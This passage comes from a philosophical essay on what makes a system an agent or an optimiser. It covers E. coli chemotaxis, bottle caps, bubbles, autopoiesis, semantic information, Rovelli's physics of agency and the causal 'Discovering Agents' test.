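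*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes another repair, which weights outcomes by how likely they would be by default, for instance if the agent didn't act. Suppose the default for the bacterium is the same cell with its sensors disabled. That cell would swim at random and end up in the richest eighth about one time in eight, so the bacterium's score remains 3 bits. The natural default for the ball is an ordinary ball in an ordinary valley, which will certainly reach the bottom, so the ball's score falls to $-\log_2 1=0$, below the bacterium's.

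This result depends on the choice of defaults. The ball again scores 10 bits if we compare it with a ball on level ground that is equally likely to stop in any cell. It seems reasonable to disable the bacterium's sensors but not to flatten the valley, because we already think the bacterium steers itself and the ball doesn't. The measure can express this judgement but can't justify it.

### The bottle cap and the Go player

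Filan's bottle cap is a problem for any measure that compares a system with its absence. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with the cap on, so the cap seems to optimize for keeping the water in, but Filan points out that it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for this purpose. His harder example is his own liver. Without it he would be dead and unable to earn money, yet it would be strange to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

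Flint's definition rightly excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction, and if some of the water gets out, nothing brings it back. For the liver, Flint argues that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting, so the question has no answer. This is sensible for livers but less satisfying for agency, because when a woman earns money by repairing bicycles, we can say that she is the part of the economy repairing them.

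Comparing an outcome with what would happen in the system's absence also produces false negatives. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines that he is playing Go well and that, unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Filan is trying to win, but his side would have a better chance without him. If it would win 99% of the time in his absence, a measure that uses his absence as the default would assign his victory about 0.014 bits of optimization, however hard he thought about his moves.

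Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is. This qualification points to a problem with requiring reliability, because a beginner who loses every game to a master is still playing to win.

Filan wants a definition that refers to a system's internal workings. In a later review of his bottle cap post, he wrote that to his knowledge nobody had produced one. The bacterium is a good place to look for the relevant mechanism because biologists understand its steering system in unusual detail.

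### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*Escherichia coli* is a gut bacterium about two micrometres long. *Extremotaxis* (Nicolau, Burrage and colleagues, 2008) describes how it swims. Each cell has about six long filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn counter-clockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a "run". If one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle becomes unstable and the cell "tumbles", which leaves it facing in a more or less random direction. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells in three dimensions and found that runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and tumbles 0.14 seconds.

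The cell is too small, and its surroundings too noisy, for it to measure the difference in concentration between its two ends. Instead, its chemistry responds to changes in concentration over time as it swims. Biologists call this steering *chemotaxis*, and it works as follows:

1. Molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, bind to receptors that cross the cell membrane.
2. Binding lowers the activity of CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors.
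3. Active CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Lower CheA activity therefore means fewer tumbles and longer runs. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so old signals fade quickly.
4. Meanwhile, other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or take them off. Methyl groups raise CheA activity. When attractant pushes the activity down, methyl groups build up until it returns to its usual level.

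Because the last step is slow, it works as a memory. The amount of attractant bound to the receptors reflects the current concentration, while the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration over the past several seconds. CheA activity depends on both, so it is below its usual level if the concentration has been rising and above it if the concentration has been falling. In a uniform solution, CheA activity returns to its usual level whatever the concentration, and the cell tumbles as often as before.

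The bacterium moves toward food without steering toward it, because it tends to swim for longer before tumbling when conditions are improving. Suppose a cell can swim only up or down a gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and picks a direction at random after each tumble. If its runs last an average of 1.1 seconds going up and 0.9 seconds going down, it gains 22 micrometres on an average upward run and loses 18 on a downward one. With tumbles of a tenth of a second, it drifts up the gradient at about 1.8 micrometres per second, or 9% of its swimming speed.

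Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information the cell uses to do this. A cell's swimming changes the concentration it meets, so its movement and the concentration are correlated even if it doesn't respond to the attractant. They therefore counted only the information that flows from the concentration to the cell's behaviour, which must be above zero for the cell to climb the gradient. To estimate it, they tracked swimming cells, exposed hundreds of immobilised cells to small steps in concentration, and recorded the response and background noise of the signalling system inside individual cells.

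In shallow gradients, a typical cell acquires only about 0.01 bits of information per second. It would need about 1 bit per second to determine before every tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. But Mattingly and colleagues derived the maximum climbing speed for a given information rate and showed that 0.01 bits per second is enough to climb at about 6% of the swimming speed. Real cells reached 66% of the maximum climbing speed, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

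Noise in the cell's own chemistry is the main limit on the information it gets. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that because of this noise, the cell's signalling system encodes only about a hundredth of the information available from the molecules arriving at its receptors. *E. coli* therefore senses poorly but uses the little it senses well, so it is closer to the ideal agent of decision theory than its zigzag path suggests.

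However, the amount of information doesn't distinguish bacteria from balls, because the slope under a ball constrains its motion far more tightly than attractant constrains a bacterium's. Any difference in how they steer must lie in what happens between the influence and the movement.

### The bacterium and the bubble

A commenter on Filan's post presses this point with the example of a pot of boiling water. Vapour bubbles form at the bottom and jitter along a pressure gradient. They grow, sometimes split or merge, and disappear at the surface. Much the same description fits bacteria in a sugar gradient. The commenter argues that bacteria look like agents only because we don't understand their workings as well as we understand those of bubbles. Anyone who disagrees has to name an internal difference between the two.

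The usual reply is that a bacterium samples its surroundings and compares the results, while a bubble only reacts. This is on the right track, but at the level of chemistry a bacterium only reacts too, so if "comparing" has a meaning here, it has to be a pattern in the reactions. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes looking into models of *E. coli* and finding huge systems of equations that are hard to interpret. He says the bacterium seems to be doing something agent-like, but there isn't a good way to get from the equations to that description.

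A bubble can be affected by its past, or stay the same size, without steering toward an outcome. A bubble that has spent longer in very hot water is larger and so generally rises faster, which means its past affects its present motion. Physics Today's *Boiling water one bubble at a time* (2016) describes how Shalabh Maroo and his colleagues used a laser to hold a vapour bubble in place for hours. The bubble stayed steady because evaporation at its base balanced condensation at its cooler parts, though nothing in it measured its size.

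A bubble's reliance on an outside gradient for its direction doesn't distinguish it from a bacterium. APS's *Zero gravity* explains that vapour bubbles in zero gravity don't rise but merge into one large bubble that clings to the heater. Without gravity, the bubble has no gradient to follow. A bacterium in a uniform solution has none either, and it also loses its direction.

Changing something inside the system is more informative than changing its surroundings. A mutant *E. coli* that lacks the receptor for aspartate still swims, feeds and divides, and it can still climb a gradient of serine, another amino acid, but it doesn't climb a gradient of aspartate. Steering toward aspartate therefore depends on a part that we can remove without stopping the bacterium from swimming. A bubble has no such part, since it will rise through a pot of water as long as it remains a bubble of vapour.

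The two kinds of memory also affect movement differently. A bubble's size affects how fast it rises but not which way it goes. The methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors can reverse the effect of a given concentration, which makes the cell tumble less if it came from a weaker solution and more if it came from a stronger one. The response depends on the difference between the present concentration and a chemical record of earlier ones, so it is reasonable to say that the bacterium compares concentrations, which a bubble doesn't do.

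The bacterium can also go wrong in a way that the bubble can't. Mattingly and colleagues used methyl-aspartate as their attractant, a chemical that *E. coli* senses but can't use as food, and the cells swam toward it anyway. This resembles the thermostat with an ice cube against its sensor. In both cases, the system responds to a signal even though the condition that usually accompanies it is absent. This can't happen to a bubble, because the difference in pressure pushes it up directly and isn't a signal of some further condition.

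So there is an internal difference, and knowing exactly how chemotaxis works doesn't remove it. But bacteria share it with some things that people hesitate to call agents. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting, whether or not that requires a model of the room. Nicolau and colleagues wrote a computer program based on running and tumbling. Its simulated particles compare recent values of a mathematical function with earlier ones and tumble more often when the values get worse. With 250 particles, the program took two or three seconds to find, to eight digits, the lowest point of a function with many misleading dips. It samples and compares in the same sense as the bacterium does. One difference is that a bacterium that never finds food eventually stops swimming, while the computer would keep running just as well if the particles never found the lowest point.

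## Having goals of one's own: self-maintenance in living and non-living systems

Many theorists of agency think a bacterium has goals of its own and a thermostat doesn't, because the bacterium's survival depends on what it does. It swims to food, from which it builds its membrane, its enzymes and the flagella it swims with. If it steers badly for long enough, it starves, whereas a thermostat comes to no harm in a cold room. The 20 °C set on the thermostat is a goal of the people who made it and set it.

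The same idea distinguishes the bacterium from the ball in a bowl. The ball is at equilibrium at the bottom and stays there without doing anything, whereas a cell that reaches equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. Barandiaran (2025) describes agents as systems far from equilibrium in which goals take the place of equilibria.

The proposal doesn't depend on who made a system or how it originated. If a biologist designed half of a bacterium's genes, its swimming would still keep it alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, describe a rival account, teleosemantics, that does depend on origins. A frog snaps at small black spots because frogs that did so in the past caught flies, and according to teleosemantics, this history makes the response about flies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that the account covers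 only things with a history of natural selection. Under teleosemantics, a protocell that chemists had just assembled would have no goals, even if it matched an evolved cell molecule for molecule.

### Autopoiesis and closure

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed an influential version of the self-maintenance idea. They called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if its processes make the components that keep those processes running and that separate the system from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, enzymes make fatty molecules, the molecules assemble into a membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together to keep working.

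In 1974, Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a very simple self-maintaining system on a grid. A catalyst turned particles of substrate into links, and the links joined into a closed chain around the catalyst. Substrate could pass through the chain, but the catalyst and loose links could not. Links in the chain decayed at random, but the catalyst kept making new links inside, so there was usually one nearby to fill the gap.

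Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later developed the idea of *organizational closure*. It relies on constraints, which channel a process without being used up by it. An enzyme constrains a reaction, and a blood vessel constrains the flow of blood. Constraints eventually wear out, so something has to rebuild them. A system has closure if its constraints depend on one another for this upkeep. The heart pushes blood through the vessels, for example, and the blood brings oxygen to the heart muscle. A thermostat lacks closure. Its sensor constrains its switch and the switch constrains a current, but neither the current nor the warm air repairs the sensor. Militello explains that closure also includes behaviour, since metabolism provides energy for movement and movement brings in food for metabolism.

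### The normativity condition

Barandiaran and colleagues belong to this tradition and take their normativity condition from it. A norm satisfies the condition only if it arises from the system's own organisation, so an engineer's opinion that a robot is doing well is irrelevant. According to them, such norms come from *precariousness*. A cell's components constantly break down, and the cell lasts only as long as it keeps replacing them. There is therefore something it ought to do to continue, and it can fail to do it. A planet can't fail in this sense, because it can't break the laws of nature.

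They also borrow an argument about identity from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A clock counts as one thing because people treat it as one, so it gets its identity from them. If everything got its identity from something else, the chain would never end. Something must therefore have an identity of its own, and Jonas thought that organisms do. The argument applies fairly well to goals, because if all goals came from somebody else's purposes, nobody could have had the first purpose. It shows that some systems have goals of their own, but not that those goals come from self-maintenance.

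The theory's most doubtful step is from what a system needs to what it ought to do. A flame needs oxygen and goes out without it, but few people would say it has failed. A defender can answer that "ought" here means only "must, if the system is to continue". That meaning is clear but weaker than the ordinary one, and it doesn't explain why continuing should be good for the system.

### Measuring what a system needs to know

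Kolchinsky and Wolpert quantify this idea. A system usually carries a lot of information about its environment, in the sense that the two are correlated. They define *semantic information* as the part that the system needs to keep existing, and propose that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information.

To find out how much a system has, they start with a *viability function*, which measures the degree to which the system still exists after a chosen time. They use negative entropy, which is high when the system is almost certain to be in one of a few states. Living things have to stay within a tiny fraction of their possible states. By one estimate, there are on the order of $2^{46,000,000}$ ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* cell for every arrangement that makes a living cell.

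The next step is to scramble the correlations. If $x_0$ is the initial state of the system and $y_0$ that of the environment, Kolchinsky and Wolpert replace their joint probability with the product of the separate ones:

$$p(x_0,y_0)\;\rightarrow\;p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$$

Each system is then as likely to be in any one environment as in any other. They let the actual and scrambled versions run, and compare the results:

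$$\text{value of information}=V_{\text{actual}}-V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any faster over the next year. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter does much worse in an unfamiliar forest, because its memories of where the food is no longer match its surroundings.

In their worked example, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places, numbered 1 to 5, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts with a correct record of where the food is and moves toward that place. It eats if it gets within one place of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating. Scrambling replaces the record with a random one. Of the 25 possible pairings of food and record, six leave the food out of reach: food at 1 with a record of 3, 4 or 5, and food at 5 with a record of 1, 2 or 3.

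A partial scramble removes only some distinctions. For example, if the record no longer distinguishes places 3, 4 and 5, an agent whose food is in any of them heads for one of the three at random.

| What the record distinguishes | Information left | Chance of missing the food |
|---|---|---|
| All five places | 2.32 bits | 0% |
| Place 1, place 5, and the middle three as a group | 1.37 bits | 0% |
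| Places 1–2 from places 3–5 | 0.97 bits | 7% |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 24% |

Losing the distinctions among the middle three places does not reduce the agent's viability, because it can reach food in any of them from where it starts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert found that 1.37 bits is the least information that preserves full viability, so this is the amount of semantic information. The remaining 0.95 bits of correlation do not affect the agent's survival.

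Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that moves away from the recorded place. It too has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the information has negative value, because the agent would survive longer with a random record. They count this as an advantage of the theory, since it allows for misleading information. But it means that we can't use the amount of semantic information to distinguish an agent that looks after itself from one that starves itself. They leave open which of their measures would be best for picking out agents.

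The measure also includes machines that lack closure, because using information to survive is a weaker condition than producing oneself. A laptop runs its fan when its processor gets hot. If someone scrambled the temperature readings, some laptops would overheat and fail, so the readings carry semantic information by this definition. But the laptop doesn't make its fan or processor, and a manufacturer decided that it should protect them.

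Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, which seems to bring back the external goals they wanted to avoid. They reply that their function applies to any physical system, and that an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve its other goals. This is a fair defence of the choice, but the calculation would work just as well with a different function. *Exploring Information and Communication Theories for Synthetic Cell Research* proposes replacing continued existence with the performance of operations that matter to the observer when studying today's synthetic cells, which are simplified cell-like systems built in the laboratory. The mathematics can measure how much information contributes to an outcome, but we need a separate argument to show that the outcome is the system's own goal.

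### Moving genes, organs and hives

Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a simpler test in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (*BioScience*). Some biologists now describe cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas, and Bourrat and Barron want to know which of these levels are candidates for having goals. They imagine moving a thing elsewhere in its biologically normal environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there, it is a candidate. If it can do so only in a particular position within a larger system, any goals are more likely to belong to that system.

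| What we move | What happens | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| A human gene | It can't replicate alone, because it lacks the starting point that DNA copying requires | No |
| A human chromosome | The cell can copy it inside the nucleus but not outside | Only relative to the nucleus |
| A retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that can spread copies of itself through the genome | It gets copied if the enzymes it needs are present, and some retrotransposons encode their own | Yes, if it has the enzymes or others supply them |
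| A cell | Free-living cells thrive, and many cells from animals survive for a time, but long motor neurons don't | Usually |
| A tissue | It generally dies unless it connects to a blood supply | Poor |
| An organ | It fails unless a surgeon reconnects it | Poor |
| An organism | It usually survives and reproduces | Yes |
| An insect colony | Beekeepers routinely move whole hives, which go on growing | Yes |

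The chromosome example shows how much depends on the choice of environment. Bourrat and Barron admit that this choice is partly arbitrary and compare it to a familiar problem about probability. A man's chance of dying this year depends on whether we class him with sixty-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners, and there is no general rule for choosing the right class. But they don't think that every system can be made to count as self-maintaining by changing the environment. Miniature organs grown in a laboratory seem to survive without a body, but they would die if placed at random in the laboratory, away from the equipment that sustains them.

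A newborn baby is a harder case for the test. It would not survive long if put down at random where people live, because it needs to be with someone who will feed it. We could count its parents as part of its normal environment, but then it is less clear why a liver's blood supply shouldn't count as part of the liver's. Bourrat and Barron answer that a candidate may need resources but mustn't need a specific configuration, though the baby's case suggests that this difference is one of degree.

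A system that passes the test is only a candidate agent. Bourrat and Barron deliberately avoid the question of whether a bacterium really represents a goal, and consider only the goals of survival and reproduction. They call purpose in this sense weak, because physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything the system does.

They also separate the question of whether a system has goals from whether goal language helps to explain it. The heart fails the relocation test, but it is often enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood, because a full mechanical account would fill a book. Goal language can be useful both for a cheetah, which is a candidate for having goals, and for a gene, which isn't. Evolutionary biologists, for example, reason about genes as if they were trying to spread. Such shorthand can suggest hypotheses, but it can also hide important details. Biologists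 once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, an idea that obscured how far the workers collectively control her.

### Flames, hurricanes and oil droplets

Some non-living things also keep themselves going. The heat of a candle flame melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, more heat turns it to vapour, and the vapour burns and gives off heat. Each of these processes depends on another and would stop without it, which is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues require of an autonomous system. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) raises a similar objection, that the definition of autopoiesis also covers non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction produces something that speeds up the same reaction.

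Kolchinsky and Wolpert can exclude some of these cases. A hurricane draws its energy from the difference between warm sea and cold air, and it would survive about as well over any other patch of warm sea under cold air, so scrambling its correlations with its surroundings does it little harm. Their comparison with the bird is uneven, though, because they follow the hurricane for an hour and the bird for a year. A bird in a strange forest would also seem fine after an hour. A fairer comparison would follow each system for the length of time over which information helps it most, and they do suggest choosing times this way. The bird would probably still depend on its correlations with its surroundings much more than the hurricane does.

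In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, Di Paolo argues that autopoiesis, or self-production, needs the addition of *adaptivity*, an organism's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the conditions it needs to survive. Self-production alone either continues or stops, so it gives no sense in which a living system could be doing better or worse. An adaptive system detects a bad trend before the trend destroys it, activates a mechanism that reverses the trend, and then switches the mechanism off. A bacterium that tumbles more often as food gets scarcer fits this description, whereas a flame in thinning air only shrinks.

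Some candles regulate their own flames. A braided wick bends as it burns, so its tip moves to the edge of the flame and burns away. This keeps the wick short and stops the flame from growing too large. But the flame didn't make the wick and can't replace it, so the flame doesn't produce the part that regulates it. To exclude this candle, a definition of agency has to require closure as well as regulation.

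Moreno's model, as Militello reports it, adds that a minimal agent has a network that produces the system and a separate subsystem that regulates the system's interactions with its environment. The subsystem depends on the network for its existence but has its own dynamics. *E. coli* fits this well, since the proteins that control its tumbling don't digest its food. A flame has no such division, because the burning that sustains it also responds to a draught.

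This reply creates a problem for another version of the theory. Barandiaran and colleagues say that regulation must come from the system as a whole. In their view, a part that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest of the system, acts like an outside constraint. Their clear case is a bacterium whose metabolism controls its swimming, but *E. coli* can follow a signal that does nothing for its metabolism, such as methyl-aspartate. They admit that reflexes and similar mechanisms raise an open question for their account.

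Self-propelled oil droplets come closer to agency than flames do. In experiments that Martin Hanczyc and colleagues published in 2007, a chemical in the oil reacted with alkaline water at the droplet's surface. The reaction set up flows that pushed the droplet into fresh solution, where the reaction could continue. So the droplet's movement changes its exchanges with the environment in a way that sustains the reaction driving it. Barandiaran and colleagues mention this work among attempts to bridge the gap between self-maintenance and behaviour. The main reason not to call the droplet an agent is that it runs on fuel that somebody put into it and that it doesn't replenish. It also has no separate part that regulates its movement.

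### Viruses and stinging bees

On the view of Moreno or Barandiaran, a virus is not an agent because it has no metabolism. It relies on a host cell to copy it and does nothing to maintain itself outside one. Dependence on a host doesn't disqualify it, because many bacteria also live only inside other organisms. Militello describes how such bacteria lose genes they no longer need. One that lives in the olive fly has lost nearly all its genes for movement and some for metabolism, but these bacteria still run a metabolism.

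Viruses do better on the relocation test. Bourrat and Barron accept retrotransposons as candidates relative to a cell, even though these rely on the cell's machinery to make their enzymes. By the same reasoning, a virus is a candidate relative to a body whose cells it can infect. Hepatitis D would pass only if hepatitis B were also present, because it needs hepatitis B's coat proteins to spread, much as some retrotransposons need enzymes that others encode.

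For viruses, it is also unclear what is supposed to survive. The particle that infects a cell doesn't outlast the infection, so infection looks like a success only if we measure success by the number of copies made rather than by whether the original particle persists.

The same problem arises with an animal that everyone agrees is alive. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, the barbs of its sting lodge in the skin, and the bee tears itself open as it pulls away. It found the intruder, flew at it and stung it, so it looks like it was clearly pursuing a goal. But stinging doesn't help maintain any of the processes that make up the bee, so the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues gives a false negative by implying that the bee isn't the agent of its own sting.

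One reply attributes the goal to the colony. A hive passes the relocation test, and the sting protects it. This explains why bees sting, but it treats the bee as something like an organ, and a bee can survive on its own for a while much better than a liver can. The sting is easier to explain on the historical account of goals, because it protected the relatives of bees that had it. Virenque and Mossio's *What is Agency?* (2023), which defends the autonomy view, lists the relationship between agency and evolution among that view's open challenges.

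Barandiaran and colleagues also reply that norms need not concern biological survival, since self-sustaining habits can set their own standards. A smoker's habit maintains itself by producing the craving that leads to the next cigarette, even as it shortens his life. This explains much human behaviour that is bad for survival, but it does little to explain why a bee stings a mammal, since the bee dies afterwards and cannot form a habit of it. It also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any recurring behaviour could count as maintaining something.

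### Robots

A warehouse robot can find a shelf, avoid people on the way and try another aisle if one is closed, without doing anything to keep itself in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system whose only norms come from outside, such as a function that an engineer fixed in advance, should not serve as a model of agency. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) make a similar distinction. They call AI systems that give an impression of pursuing goals "agentic" and reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves. They think only organisms currently qualify as agential.

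Self-maintenance in machines comes in degrees, though. The warehouse robot might return to its charger when its battery runs low. In the 2000s, engineers in Bristol built a robot that ran on electricity from bacteria digesting dead flies. Both machines depend on the energy they take in, but neither could make itself a new motor. Barandiaran and colleagues don't rule out agency in robots in principle. They suggest that a robot's patterns of behaviour might one day sustain themselves as habits do, which would give the robot norms of its own without a metabolism.

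The disagreement about the robot that never recharges itself is over whether a system can pursue a goal that isn't its own. Everyday speech seems to allow this. A courier who doesn't care what is in a parcel is still trying to deliver it, and she is clearly an agent. A defender of the self-maintenance requirement can reply that she does it for her wages, while the robot gets nothing from the delivery.

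## Acting rather than being acted on

When a courier delivers a parcel, she acts and the parcel is acted on, regardless of whose goal the delivery serves. Barandiaran and colleagues try to capture this difference with their condition of interactional asymmetry, which requires an agent to drive its exchanges with the environment at least some of the time. The condition is hard to state in physical terms, because the courier's hand pushes on the parcel exactly as hard as the parcel pushes on her hand.

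### Swimmers, birds and billiard balls

Correlation doesn't reveal who is acting. Suppose a swimmer holds her place opposite a tree while the current speeds up and slows down. Her effort rises and falls with the current, and the current always changes first, so an observer with only the correlations might conclude that the river was driving her. Her position, which she is controlling, has no correlation with the current because she keeps it steady.

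The source of the energy doesn't show what is acting either. If the swimmer heads straight across at 1 metre per second while the current carries her downstream at 2, the current accounts for four fifths of her kinetic energy relative to the bank, but she is still the one crossing the river. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a gliding bird, which can gain height in rising air without flapping. A dead leaf can do the same, and in both cases nearly all the energy comes from the air. Conversely, a hot stone dropped into a bucket of water heats the water with its own energy, but nobody would call that an action.

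The bird also controls the coupling, because it can change what the air does to it by changing the angle of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues understand asymmetry this way, which gives the right answer for birds and most leaves. But a leaf that curls as it dries also changes how the wind carries it. Saying that the bird moves its wings whereas the leaf merely curls assumes the distinction we were trying to explain. Having an earlier cause doesn't set the curling apart either, since the bird's movements have earlier causes too, such as the gust it has just felt.

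The basic laws of physics don't provide the missing asymmetry. As the physicist Carlo Rovelli explains in *Agency in Physics* (2020), the laws governing an elastic collision between two balls work equally well backwards in time. We say that the first ball changed the second ball's later velocity because we treat the past as fixed. Someone who treated the future as fixed could equally say the collision changed the second ball's earlier velocity.

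### The causes that an account leaves out

Rovelli concludes that agency is a feature of how we describe events. His example is a gas that heats up when compressed, whether by a person pushing a piston or by a wind driving air down a mountainside. For someone studying the gas, both are agents, because they start from the compression and ignore whatever led to it. In general, a system is an agent when we leave its physical links to earlier causes out of our description.

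Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent by the reason the account leaves them out. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an *external* agent if we aren't interested in where it came from. A computer that controls a door is an *internal* agent, since we could reconstruct its workings. A system that follows truly probabilistic laws is a *random* agent. A man deciding whether to open a door is an *independent* agent, because his internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Rovelli also names a *supernatural* agent, which would obey no physical laws, and sets it aside.

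This doesn't make agency entirely arbitrary, because choosing has a physical cost. Rovelli models it with a hot system that occasionally touches one of $N$ parts of a colder world. Each contact usually passes some heat to that part, which stays warmer than the others for a while. The contact has in effect picked one of $N$ alternatives, which produces $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and an increase in entropy has to pay for them. Roughly,

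$$\log_2 N<\frac{t}{\tau}\cdot\frac{C\,(T_a-T_w)}{T_w}$$

where $t$ is the average time between contacts, $\tau$ is how long the hot system takes to cool, $C$ is its heat capacity in units of Boltzmann's constant, and $T_a$ and $T_w$ are the temperatures of the hot system and the world. If the temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is zero and no choice is possible. The same increase in entropy explains why agents affect the future and not the past.

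If Rovelli is right, no agents can be found in a complete microscopic description of the world. To find them, we have to choose a coarser description, such as one in terms of people and doors, and look for places where it isn't enough to predict what comes next. But this search also finds roulette wheels. Rovelli describes independent agency as unpredictable, irreversible, productive of information, and detectable in its later effects. A spin of a roulette wheel with 37 pockets has all four properties, and produces about 5.2 bits of information.

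Rovelli's distinction can also misclassify people. He says that if a person's values fully explain her choice, she is an internal agent, like a computer playing chess. A woman who always keeps her promises would then be less independent than one who keeps them unpredictably. His account explains how talk of agents can be compatible with physics, but unpredictability is a poor test of who is acting.

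### Organisms as causes

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, defend the opposite view, that an organism as a whole can be a cause in its own right. They want to rule out three other explanations of what an organism does: that the environment determines it, that some part inside the organism determines it, and that everything happens at the level of the smallest particles. They propose eight criteria.

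| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A physical boundary, and work to stay out of equilibrium with the surroundings |
| Persistence | Lasting through time, which organisms do by constantly renewing themselves |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that starts inside the system and doesn't wait for a stimulus |
| Holistic integration | Parts that depend on one another too much for any one of them to be the cause |
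| Low-level indeterminacy | Microscopic physics that doesn't fully fix what happens next |
| Multiple realisability | Effects that depend on a large-scale pattern and not on its exact microscopic details |
| Historicity | A past, through evolution or learning, that explains why the system responds as it does |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole system and not just for its parts |

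Endogenous activity is the main evidence that organisms act rather than merely respond to their environment. Potter and Mitchell cite brain-imaging research in which a task changed activity in the relevant areas by only 1–2% of the background level. A stimulus therefore reaches a brain that is already active, and its effect depends on what the brain was doing.

Multiple realisability is the main argument against treating the particles as the cause. Suppose a neuron has five inputs and fires if at least three are active. Of the 32 possible input patterns, 16 make it fire. Replacing one of these 16 with another does not change whether the neuron fires, but dropping below three active inputs does. "At least three inputs were active" therefore explains the firing better than a list of which inputs were active, and much better than the position of every ion.

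This also shows where Potter and Mitchell disagree with Rovelli, since all three accept that everything large-scale depends on microscopic physics. Rovelli thinks the person describing a system leaves out the details, while Potter and Mitchell think the system itself can discard them, as a neuron's threshold does whether or not anyone is describing it. Potter and Mitchell are more convincing here, but their point isn't enough to identify agents, because a thermostat's switch also responds in the same way to countless arrangements of air molecules. They still need historicity and agent-level normativity to explain why the neuron's threshold serves a purpose of the organism.

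Low-level indeterminacy is the most contestable criterion. Potter and Mitchell appeal to quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for what happens next, and they say this indeterminacy is necessary for higher-level causes. But physicists disagree about whether the randomness is fundamental, and Rovelli thinks it makes no difference to agency. The argument about the neuron doesn't seem to depend on indeterminacy either, because a neuron in a deterministic world would be insensitive to the same details.

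Holistic integration is doubtful for a different reason. Potter and Mitchell point out that a bacterium's metabolic state alters its response to the same chemical, and infer that the chemotactic pathway isn't the cause of its swimming. That doesn't follow, since a switch turns on a lamp even though the lamp's brightness depends on the voltage in the rest of the house. If historicity is strictly necessary, it would exclude a newly assembled protocell, as teleosemantics does. Potter and Mitchell treat all eight criteria as matters of degree, which weakens these objections but doesn't settle how fully an agent must meet each criterion.

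### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for agents by experiment. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price.

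Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and ends up on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse reached its chosen side only 25% of the time, heading right would succeed only 30% of the time and the mouse should head left.

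To represent this, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of the cheese being in each place. Moving the mouse by hand in one trial changes an ordinary variable, while changing the ice for a long run of trials changes a mechanism variable and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change.

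The procedure for finding agents then has three steps:

1. For every pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. In the example, there are arrows from the ice and the cheese odds to the mouse's decision rule.
2. Test whether each arrow between mechanisms is *terminal*, which means that it leads from something the agent values for its own sake. The response has to survive when the valued variable no longer affects anything else, and to disappear when the agent's choice no longer affects anything. The arrow from the cheese odds passes. The arrow from the ice fails, because a mouse whose position had no effect on its chance of cheese would stop adjusting to the ice.
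3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The test works well on the earlier cases. If the swimmer's strokes began to push her the other way, she would soon change them, whereas a log has no policy to change. The test also doesn't depend on where the energy comes from.

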